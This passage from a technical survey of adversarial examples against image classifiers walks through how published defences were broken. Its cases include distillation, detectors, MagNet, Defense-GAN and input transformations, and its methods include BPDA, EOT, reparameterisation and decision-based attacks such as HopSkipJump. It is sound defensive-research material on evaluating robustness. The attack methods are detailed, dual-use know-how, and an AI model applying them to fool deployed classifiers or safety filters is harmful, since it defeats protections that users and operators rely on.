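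The untargeted ImageNet distance of 0.32 is about a tenth of today's standard budget of 3.0. Because the attack changes colour values in whole brightness steps, a perturbation of this length can alter at most about 6,700 of the image's 268,203 colour values, by one step each.

The new attack succeeded on every image for both distilled networks, with T = 100. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation provides "only marginal value". This is a fair description for MNIST, where the average distance for a random target rose by 25%. On CIFAR-10, that distance rose by 82% and the distance to the easiest class more than doubled, so both "only marginal value" and their remark that the L2 attack performed "slightly worse" understate the relative increase.

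The gain was small in absolute terms. A perturbation of length 0.60, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by less than three brightness steps. The result also falls far short of the near-immunity that a 5% attack success rate had suggested.

It is unclear how much of the CIFAR-10 increase is real robustness. Both distances are upper bounds on the smallest adversarial perturbation, and the attack may have come closer to that minimum on the ordinary network. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation with the average distance (−0.05), even though the older pixel attack failed more often as the temperature rose. Temperature therefore cannot explain the 25% increase on MNIST, which may come from the soft labels or from chance differences between training runs. Carlini and Wagner do not report this test for CIFAR-10.

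### High-confidence examples

An attacker can avoid using a defended network's gradients by attacking an ordinary network and hoping that the adversarial examples transfer to the defended one. Carlini and Wagner therefore argue that a defence has to block transfer as well as direct attacks. They raised κ to make transfer more likely, since a higher κ pushes an example farther into the target class.

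Carlini and Wagner first trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data. As they raised the attack's confidence parameter κ from 0 to 20, the share of adversarial examples that transferred from one network to the other rose steadily to nearly 100%. When the second network was distilled, transfer was harder and reached 100% only at κ = 40.

High-confidence adversarial examples need larger perturbations. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran a similar experiment with two undefended MNIST networks. They got 98% of examples to transfer at an average L2 distance of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for a direct attack. Transfer at that distance can expose masked gradients, but it is weak evidence about robustness at an L2 budget of 1 or 2.

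In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that their defence had failed, attributed the failure to gradient masking, and proposed a new version. It keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an outlier class for suspicious images. To create the new labels, it runs the first network 20 times with random dropout and gives the outlier class more weight on images where the logits vary more.

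On MNIST, the new version correctly handled a large share of the perturbations shorter than 4 made by two older attacks. An attack based on Carlini and Wagner's method could still evade it at certain confidence settings. Papernot and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary. They also observe that perturbations longer than 5 start to change what the digit looks like, another reason to be careful with transfer results at 5.1.

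### Ten detectors

By 2017, many researchers had turned from classifying adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers who did not know about the detector, knew everything about it, or knew only how its designers had trained it.

An attack against a known detector must fool both the detector and the classifier. When the detector was a separate network, Carlini and Wagner combined its output with the classifier's logits to make one classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". They then ran their L2 attack on this combined classifier, targeting one of the ordinary classes. The table gives mean L2 distances before and after each defence. "Missed" means that the detector did not reliably detect even the standard attack, which was not designed to evade it.

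| What the detector uses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 2.05 → 2.26 | Missed; under 5% longer |
| A second network that examines the image | 2.05 → 2.31 | Missed; under 5% longer |
| A second network that examines hidden layers | – | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Unusual use of minor principal components | Evaded | Missed |
| Only the leading principal components | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network | – |
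| Principal components of hidden layers | Missed | Missed |
| A statistical test on a set of images | Missed | Missed |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | 2.05 → 3.81 | Missed |
| Disagreement between random dropout runs | 2.05 → 3.68 | 1.1, about five times the undefended distance |
| Blurring before classification | No increase | – |

Principal components are the directions in which a set of images varies, ranked by how much it varies along each. Adversarial digits had unusually large coefficients on the lowest-ranked components, which seemed to be a general sign of tampering. Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to the borders of MNIST images, where pixels are almost always black and attacks had slightly brightened some. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders.

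Several detectors had looked good when tested against weak attacks. The network that examines hidden layers caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against the stronger L2 attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of examples and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary images.

Dropout was the most effective defence. The defence classifies the image many times with different neurons switched off and rejects it if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack treated this variation as an extra class, but the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The measure of variation used probabilities, which again made it difficult to find a suitable c. Carlini and Wagner then summed the logit loss over many fixed copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and the attack's success rate rose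 to 98%.

Carlini and Wagner regard dropout as the only one of the ten detectors they did not completely break. An attacker has to fool many random versions of the network, which is about as hard as making an example transfer between networks. Even so, they found the CIFAR-10 perturbations of length 1.1 imperceptible. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so some of these results depend on Carlini and Wagner's reconstructions.

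### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combines detection with repair, using autoencoders trained only on ordinary images. It rejects images that an autoencoder reproduces badly. On CIFAR-10, it also rejects images whose predicted probabilities change too much after reconstruction. It classifies an autoencoder's reconstruction of each remaining image, in the hope that this removes small perturbations.

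MagNet rejected or correctly classified 99.5% of the MNIST examples and 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 examples made with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack against the unprotected classifier. Meng and Chen acknowledged that an attacker who knew all of MagNet's weights could defeat it. They claimed security only against an attacker who knows the design and the classifier's weights but not the autoencoders' weights. To keep the autoencoders' weights unpredictable, they trained eight autoencoders and chose one at random.

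In their test of this idea on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed above 80%. However, each attack targeted only one autoencoder. It nearly always succeeded when MagNet used that one and failed more than 90% of the time when MagNet used another. With eight to choose from, accuracy should be about ⅞ of 92.5%, or 81%, which is what they measured. The result therefore depended on the attacker preparing for only one of the eight.

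In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained their own 32 autoencoders and searched for perturbations that fooled all of them at once. To help the examples transfer, they set κ to 1 and made their detectors stricter than MagNet's. Without access to the defender's autoencoders, they succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. For a random target class, MagNet increased the average distance from the original image from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

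They also defeated APE-GAN, which tries to remove perturbations with a generative network, and a defence that trains on noisy images and limits the output of each neuron. APE-GAN raised the distances from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. The second defence raised them from 2.04 to 2.58 on MNIST and from 0.56 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10.

### What the published distances had measured

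On the undistilled CIFAR-10 network, the average L2 distance was 0.85 with DeepFool and 0.17 with the Carlini and Wagner attack. Distilling the network raised the second figure only to 0.36. The choice of attack therefore changed the result more than the defence did, and published robustness figures had depended as much on the attack as on the network.

With DeepFool's mean of 0.85, most images could appear safe at an L2 budget of 0.5. But with a mean of 0.17, at most 34% of images can have a minimum distance above 0.5, since a larger share would push the mean higher. The same calculation for the distilled network gives at most 72%. The true shares may be much lower.

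Comparing distances from different papers is risky even when the attack is the same. Carlini and Wagner's own average distances for undefended CIFAR-10 networks include 0.169, 0.30, 0.33, 0.43 and 0.56. That range is wider than the effect of nearly every defence they tested, so the distance for a defended network means little without the distance for the same network undefended.

Carlini and Wagner asked designers of defences to run a strong L2 attack directly on the defended network, then test whether high-confidence adversarial examples transfer to it. After MagNet, they added that the attack should be adapted to the defence, using a local copy if the real one is secret. In 2018, researchers applied this approach to a new group of defences and named their common fault "obfuscated gradients". Others worked on attacks that needed far fewer steps.

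## Obfuscated gradients and the defences of 2018

In 2018, ICLR accepted 13 papers on defences against adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They found that seven of the nine mainly made gradients useless to an attacker. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. (The first version of the paper counted only eight defences. The final version added a variant of adversarial training.)

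Only two of the nine tests used the L2 norm. One was on a set of image transformations for ImageNet, and the other was on Defense-GAN, a defence for MNIST.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

Gradient masking had already misled researchers in the PDF experiments of 2013 and in evaluations of defensive distillation. Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from the defence's design. They describe three kinds and a way to overcome each.

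A gradient is shattered when it does not exist or is wrong, because the defence includes a step that cannot be differentiated or because of numerical errors. Suppose a defender takes the two-pixel classifier from earlier sections, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, and rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying. For the image (0.6, 0.8), the score is 3 and the original boundary is 0.6 away. Changing a pixel by less than 0.05 no longer changes the score, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the image unchanged.

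The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real defence, but when computing the gradient, replaces the awkward step with a similar function that has a useful derivative. If the step g changes the image only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

In the example, this gradient is always (3, 4). Following it downhill gives these results:

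| Distance moved | Image | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | (0.48, 0.64) | (0.5, 0.6) | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | (0.36, 0.48) | (0.4, 0.5) | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | (0.30, 0.40) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | (0.24, 0.32) | (0.2, 0.3) | −0.2 |

Rounding stopped ordinary gradient descent without making the classifier more robust. It even brought the nearest misclassified image slightly closer, since (0.249, 0.349) is 0.57 away and also rounds to (0.2, 0.3).

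BPDA also works on a layer inside a network, as long as the attacker can find a differentiable function close to that layer. Athalye and colleagues stress that this function should replace the layer only in the backward pass. When they used the replacement in both passes, the attack failed completely on one defence and was many times less effective on another.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the image or the network at random. A gradient computed for one random draw may be of little use for the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), is to attack the average result. If the defence applies a random transformation t to the image, then

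∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ ∇ₓ f(tⱼ(x)),

where t₁ to tₖ are fresh draws at every step. Averaging k independent draws reduces the random error in the gradient by a factor of √k. Carlini and Wagner had used a similar idea against the dropout detector, but with a fixed set of random networks.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a long loop, such as an optimisation that cleans the image. Back-propagation through the loop multiplies the gradient by a factor at each step. Over 200 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to less than a billionth of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 200 million times larger.

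One remedy is reparameterisation, in which the attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop g does not change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then writes the image as x = h(z) and follows the gradient of f(h(z)), which does not pass through the loop.

For example, suppose the loop moves every two-pixel image to the nearest point where both pixels are equal. Then h(z) = (z, z), and f(h(z)) = 7z − 2 changes sign at z = 2/7. The resulting adversarial example is about 0.60 from (0.6, 0.8). An attacker who could also use images with unequal pixels could find one 0.59 away, so reparameterisation can slightly overstate the minimum distance.

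### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is masking its gradients:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative attacks.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation does not reach 100% success.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

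Each of these signs means that an attack has missed adversarial examples it should have been able to find. An attack with no limit on the perturbation, for instance, should always succeed, because it can replace the image with a photograph of something else. For random sampling, "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" suggests trying at least 100,000 points within the perturbation bound.

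The designers' own results sometimes showed these signs. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A classifier that combined this encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% under a black-box one.

### The seven L∞ defences

The table summarises the seven tests that used the L∞ norm. Some of the designers' figures come from robust-ml, a public register of defences and independent analyses. The budget is 0.031, or about 8/255, unless the table gives another.

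| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy after the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 51% at 4/255 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
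| Adversarial training with a unified embedding | CIFAR-10 | 16% at 0.015 | Not reduced |

The two forms of adversarial training were the only defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Adding other defences to adversarial training did not help. The accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone, probably because its designers had trained it against a weak attack. PixelDefend, which moves an image to a more probable one nearby, did not make an adversarially trained network more robust.

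Xie and colleagues had tested their defence, random resizing and padding, against an attack on a small, fixed set of random patterns. They considered an attack on many more patterns "computationally impossible". EOT draws new patterns at each step instead of covering them all. It succeeded on every image, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

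Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how the distances from an image to its neighbours are distributed in each layer of the network. The designers of a detector based on this measure told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence, although they had argued that it was hard to evade. High-confidence adversarial examples made for the unprotected network, with no attempt to evade the detector, passed as ordinary images 97% of the time, compared with 98% for unaltered images.

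### Image transformations on ImageNet

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tried to remove perturbations before classifying an image. They tested five transformations:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops and averages the network's predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value in 3 bits, leaving eight possible levels.
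- JPEG compression discards fine detail.
- Total variation minimisation discards a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the smoothest image consistent with the rest.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5 × 5 patches of unaltered photographs, chosen from a database of a million patches for their similarity to the original patches.

"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" judged total variation minimisation and image quilting the most promising defences because both are random and hard to differentiate. The researchers trained a separate network on images processed by each transformation, then attacked those networks. The adversarial perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.06 times that of the original image. An average ImageNet image has an L2 length of about 197, so the perturbations had a length of roughly 12, four times today's standard budget.

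| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Fast gradient sign | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% |

These accuracies are high for such large perturbations, but the attacker in this test did not know about the transformations. The attacker used the network's weights to attack it directly, and the defence then transformed the finished adversarial image. Guo and colleagues call this a gray-box setting. They expected their defences to resist an informed attacker too, but left attacks designed to circumvent the defences to future work.

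The L2 attack was also weaker than it could have been. Guo and colleagues ran it for 100 steps and then scaled the perturbation to the desired L2 norm, but an attack that searched at that norm could have found a better direction. The first warning sign of obfuscated gradients also appears in the results for total variation minimisation, where the one-step attack reduced accuracy more than any of the iterative attacks.

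Athalye and colleagues attacked the complete system, including the transformation. They used EOT for cropping, BPDA for bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and both together for total variation minimisation and quilting. Whenever they used BPDA, they treated the transformation as if it left the image unchanged. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 random test images, with a random wrong class as the target for each.

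At a relative perturbation length of 0.01, the best defences had kept more than 60% accuracy against the original attacks. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong label every time. Guo and colleagues replied that the defence may be stronger if the attacker lacks complete information about the quilting process, a different threat model that Athalye and colleagues did not test. Carlini and Wagner had defeated MagNet, whose autoencoders were kept secret from the attacker, by training their own.

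Athalye and colleagues give the size of this perturbation as 0.005 in their summary table but as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in the text. The table must be right, because a relative length of 0.01 is a total length of about 1.97 for an average 224 × 224 image, and dividing by √150,528 gives a root-mean-square change of 0.0051. A root-mean-square change of 0.05 would be a relative length of about 0.1, which is larger than the 0.06 that Guo and colleagues used in their main tests, but in the text they describe the budget as the smallest that Guo and colleagues considered.

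The attacked network takes larger images, of 299 × 299 pixels, so 0.005 converts to a total L2 length of 0.005 × √268,203, or about 2.6. Per colour value, this is about two-thirds of today's standard ImageNet budget.

None of the five transformations therefore gave measurable protection at an L2 budget of about 2.6, but they may have helped at smaller budgets. Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations with an average L2 length of only 0.96 to reach a random wrong class on an undefended ImageNet network, and a test at one budget cannot show whether the transformations increased that distance. Athalye and colleagues attacked the transformations only one at a time, because earlier work had found that combinations are usually not much stronger than their best component.

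Pixel Deflection, another L2 defence for ImageNet, failed in the same way. It replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, and robust-ml lists its claimed accuracy as 81%. A later BPDA attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

### Defense-GAN on MNIST

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) also rebuilt each image before classifying it, but with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator G learns to turn a short random vector z into a realistic image, while a second network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A generator trained on ordinary digits should be able to reproduce the digit in an adversarial image but not the perturbation.

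To classify an image x, Defense-GAN looks for the vector z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖₂².

Defense-GAN takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points, picks the best z, and gives G(z) to the classifier. An attacker who wants to differentiate through the whole defence has to propagate the gradient back through all 200 steps. Samangouei and colleagues considered this an advantage because it makes white-box attacks difficult.

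The Defense-GAN paper reports that the defence kept between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy on four MNIST classifiers under a white-box version of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, compared with between 2% and 4% for MagNet.

These results contain two of the warning signs. Carlini and Wagner's attack does not limit the length of the perturbation, so it should eventually fool any classifier, but here it almost always failed. It even left one undefended network with 14% accuracy, so the 100-step version used was already weak.

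The one-step sign attack also did better without access to the defence. With a budget of 0.3 per pixel, the white-box attack produced an error rate of 1.2% on one of the classifiers, while the black-box attack produced 6.9% or 8.6%, depending on the substitute network. The other three classifiers showed the same pattern.

Samangouei and colleagues also found that accuracy under the white-box sign attack rose from 94.7% to 98.8% when they increased the number of gradient steps from 25 to 200, and concluded that more steps make the defence more robust. The increase is poor evidence of robustness, because more steps also make the gradient harder to compute and help the defence reproduce ordinary digits more accurately.

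Athalye and colleagues tested Defense-GAN in two ways. They first assumed that it always finds the best possible z, in which case it would leave any image made by the generator unchanged. This allowed them to use reparameterisation and search for adversarial examples among the generator's own images:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · loss(G(z)).

After 50,000 steps per image, the attack succeeded every time. The average L2 norm of the perturbations was 1.46 times that for an undefended classifier. The idea behind Defense-GAN offers only a modest gain because the generator can produce images that look like one digit but that the classifier labels as another.

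These adversarial examples did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search for z is imperfect, so it changed the images slightly, which was enough to restore the correct label. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, treating the search as if it returned the original image, and reduced accuracy to 55%. They counted this attack as a partial success and their attacks on the other six obfuscated defences as complete successes.

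The size of these perturbations is harder to interpret. According to the paper, the maximum is 0.0051, with L2 distances normalised by the number of pixels. The total L2 length would be 0.0051 × √784, or 0.14, if this figure is a root-mean-square change, and √(0.0051 × 784), or 2.0, if it is a mean square.

The appendix makes a third reading more likely, that the normalised distance is the total L2 distance divided by the number of pixels, 784. For the undefended classifier, it gives an average L2 distance of 1.45 before normalisation and 0.0019 after, and 1.45/784 is 0.0019. On this reading, the distance under the reparameterised attack was 0.0027 × 784, or 2.1, and the maximum under BPDA was 0.0051 × 784, or 4.0.

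The appendix rules out 0.14 but not quite 2.0, which would be correct if the 1.45 were a squared length, as some of Carlini and Wagner's earlier figures probably were. But they measured an average length of 1.36 on another undefended MNIST network, so the 1.45 is probably a length too, and 4.0 is the better estimate.

The two L2 defences therefore have almost the same number in the paper's summary table, about 0.005, but in different units. The ImageNet figure cannot be the perturbation's total length divided by the number of values in the image, because the length would then be 0.005 × 268,203, or about 1,341, and the distance from a completely black image to a completely white one is only 518.

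A budget of 4.0 is large for MNIST. The most similar image of a different digit is usually less than 9 away, so a perturbation can cover almost half that distance. Defense-GAN's 55% accuracy at this budget is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and the attack that produced it used a rough approximation of the gradient. If its robust accuracy were that high, Defense-GAN would be far more robust than an ordinary network.

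Chen, Xie and Zhu later found a better way to compute the gradient, by tracing the search for z backwards step by step. They report that their attack breaks Defense-GAN more effectively than BPDA does. It also did better against ABS, another defence that classifies digits by searching through generative models. Robust-ml lists a claimed accuracy of 80% for ABS on MNIST at an L2 budget of 1.5.

### A mistake in one of the attacks

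Stochastic activation pruning switches off neurons at random, keeping those with large outputs more often, and scales up the remaining outputs to compensate. Its lead designer, Guneet Dhillon, discovered with Carlini that the 2018 attack had targeted a weakened copy of the defence. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) explains that the original defence averages its output over many random runs. Carlini had left out this step when rebuilding the defence, and had then kept twice the intended number of samples per layer to restore accuracy on ordinary images.

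Against a correct copy that averaged 100 runs, the original attack produced the chosen wrong label for fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images, even after more than 10,000 steps. Adversarial examples made for the same network without pruning did better, succeeding 70% of the time, which was the second warning sign.

The successful transfer led Dhillon and Carlini to try another attack. They ran images through the defended network but computed gradients as if no neurons had been switched off, which is a form of BPDA. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The original conclusion about the defence was therefore correct, although the original experiment had not supported it.

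Dhillon and Carlini add that they found the error only because both groups had published their code. They also warn that BPDA often makes an attack worse, since it follows an incorrect gradient. A failed BPDA attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

### Passing the checklist

Athalye and colleagues wrote that their five warning signs might not identify every case of gradient masking. Other researchers nevertheless used the signs as a test, arguing that a defence with none of them must be truly robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that use the list in this way and offer a counterexample.

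The counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs and learns the amount during adversarial training. Its designers had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them at an L∞ budget of 4/255. They used a ten-step gradient attack, first in its ordinary form and then with gradients averaged over 25 random draws.

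| Network | Ordinary attack | Attack with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 without noise | 50.9% | – |
| ResNet-50 with noise, one strength per layer | 60.6% | 44.5% |

The noise seemed to add almost ten percentage points of robust accuracy, but with EOT, the noisy network was more than six points worse than the network without noise. Four other versions of the noise on the same network also fell below the original, as did a transformer trained on all 1,000 classes.

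Popovic and colleagues rely on the designers' report that the defence passes the checklist and do not describe repeating the check on their own networks. Even so, the result undermines the reasoning behind the checklist. All five signs compare one attack with another, so a defence can pass if it weakens every attack by a similar amount. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist for random defences, but warn that this may not catch every case.

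### Adaptive attacks as the standard

Athalye and colleagues conclude that every paper on a defence should include an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the designers change the defence in response, they have to attack it again. A collection of existing attacks is not enough because, as Carlini points out in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, there are often thousands of ways to make any fixed attack fail without improving security.

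Researchers should also combine attacks image by image. If one attack succeeds on half of the test images and another succeeds on the other half, each leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can use either one reduces accuracy to zero. In a conference talk on the paper, Athalye and colleagues advised researchers to use at least 100 gradient steps and perhaps 1,000, to try attacks that need no gradients, and to plot accuracy against the size of the perturbation. They also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

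In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned this kind of advice into *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide for designers and reviewers that they planned to keep updating. Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry then tested 13 newer defences to see whether evaluations had improved. Carlini reports in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020) that they broke all 13.

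Designers had become more careful, and only three of the 13 papers lacked an adaptive attack. But the attacks in the other ten were too weak, often because the defence made gradient descent difficult. Many of the papers argued at length that their results did not come from masked gradients. For most of the 13, the new attacks reduced accuracy to the level of an undefended network. The four researchers needed different attacks for different defences, and concluded that nobody can fully automate an adaptive attack.

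Carlini gives three reasons why weak evaluations persisted. Strong attacks are hard to design, especially for people without a security background. Each major machine-learning conference received 50 to 100 papers on defences, too many for the available experts to review. And researchers who break their own defence usually have nothing to publish. Carlini also complains that reviewers expect a defence to work under every threat model, which discourages papers that make a modest claim and support it well.

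The four researchers chose 13 defences they found interesting, so the result does not estimate how often published defences fail. Carlini leaves open the possibility that defences were improving, since their designers at least tried to break them.

Standard collections of attacks such as AutoAttack have since made classifiers easier to compare, but they do not replace adaptive attacks. These collections can also overstate robustness, as the 2026 tests by Scionis and colleagues showed for one ImageNet classifier.

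## More reliable measurements of the minimum distance, from 2017

The failed defences of 2018 had misled attackers who followed gradients. Masking a gradient does not change the classifier's labels, so it cannot mislead an attacker who uses only those labels. In December 2017, Brendel and colleagues published the Boundary Attack, the first effective attack of this kind on deep networks that classify photographs. Other researchers still used gradients, but designed attacks that needed less computation and were less sensitive to settings such as the step size.

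### The Boundary Attack

Most attacks start at the original image and search for the decision boundary. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label and brings it closer to the original. The starting image is random noise or, for a targeted attack, a photograph of the target class. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction and scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original.
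2. Move sideways in that direction, keeping the distance from the original the same.
3. If the label is still wrong, move slightly towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong, and otherwise discard it.

If the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves cross it and fail. The attack therefore shortens these moves when far fewer than half succeed and lengthens them when half or more do. It adjusts the move towards the original in a similar way and has converged when that move shrinks to almost nothing. Ten runs on one photograph ended at two different adversarial images, about equally far from the original.

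Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three gradient attacks, using Carlini and Wagner's networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table shows their scores converted to median L2 lengths.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 (ImageNet) | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 5.7 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| DeepFool | 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
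| Boundary Attack | 1.7 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were about as short as DeepFool's. On the other three networks, they were 15% to 28% longer than those of the best gradient attack. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million forward passes per image on average, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 7 forward and 37 backward passes for DeepFool.

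Defensive distillation raised the attack's median distance from 1.7 to 1.8 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10. In Carlini and Wagner's earlier results on CIFAR-10, distillation had more than doubled the mean distance for the easiest class, from 0.17 to 0.36. Medians and means are not directly comparable, but the smaller rise suggests that part of the earlier increase came from Carlini and Wagner's attack rather than the network.

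### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack learns little from a failed move, which it simply discards. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used failed and successful moves alike to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. At a point x on the boundary, their attack tries B random directions u₁ to u_B of length 1 and computes

g = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b,

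where δ is a small distance and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The directions that lead to a wrong label add up, and the others count in reverse.

For the two-pixel classifier from earlier sections, the direction that lowers the score fastest is (−0.6, −0.8). If the attack tries one step right, left, up and down from the boundary, the steps left and down give the wrong label, so g = (−0.5, −0.5), which is 8 degrees off. The estimate is much rougher in more dimensions. With 100 queries on CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between g and the true normal is about 0.14 for a flat boundary. A single random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.014, so the 100 queries raise the cosine about tenfold.

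In each round, the attack first finds the boundary by a binary search on the line between the current image and the original. It then estimates the normal to the boundary at that point. Finally, it steps along the normal towards the misclassified side, halving the step until the new image is misclassified. The next binary search usually meets the boundary closer to the original.

The table gives median L2 distances for untargeted attacks after a fixed number of queries.

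| Network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (MNIST) | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| ResNet (CIFAR-10) | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

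HopSkipJump's advantage is largest with few queries, and on MNIST it has almost disappeared by 20,000 queries. On ImageNet, neither attack had converged. The 0.84 is about seven times the 0.12 that the Boundary Attack reached on a ResNet-50 with over a million queries.

Chen and colleagues write that untargeted HopSkipJump matches Carlini and Wagner's attack on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. But they compare it with Carlini and Wagner's mean L2 distance for a random target class, 0.96. The untargeted figure was 0.32, though on a different network from the one Chen and colleagues tested, so the gap is wider than they suggest. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

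The attack did well against defences that mask gradients. On a distilled MNIST network, it fooled the classifier on 91% of images at an L2 budget of 3.0 with 2,000 queries. At the same budget, it succeeded 93% of the time against a defence that takes a vote over random points near the image. Chen and colleagues recommend it as a first test of any new defence. They add that a defender could hinder all such attacks by limiting queries near the boundary or by answering "unknown" when confidence is low.

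Where gradients are available, an attacker can combine the two ideas. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) describes an attack that starts from a distant adversarial image and follows the boundary towards the original image, but uses the gradient to choose each step. The gradient is most likely to be reliable near the boundary. The attack needed fewer queries than the attacks it was compared with and was less sensitive to its settings in almost all the cases tested.

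### An MNIST network that looked robust

Madry and colleagues had trained an MNIST network on adversarial examples with an L∞ budget of 0.3, and it had withstood every attack so far. Using their own gradient attacks, they measured a median L2 distance above 5, several times that of an ordinary network. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked the same network with many methods and kept the shortest perturbation for each image.

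| Median L2 distance | Ordinary network | Madry and colleagues | Network with black-and-white input | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.2 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Iterative L2 gradient attack | 1.1 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
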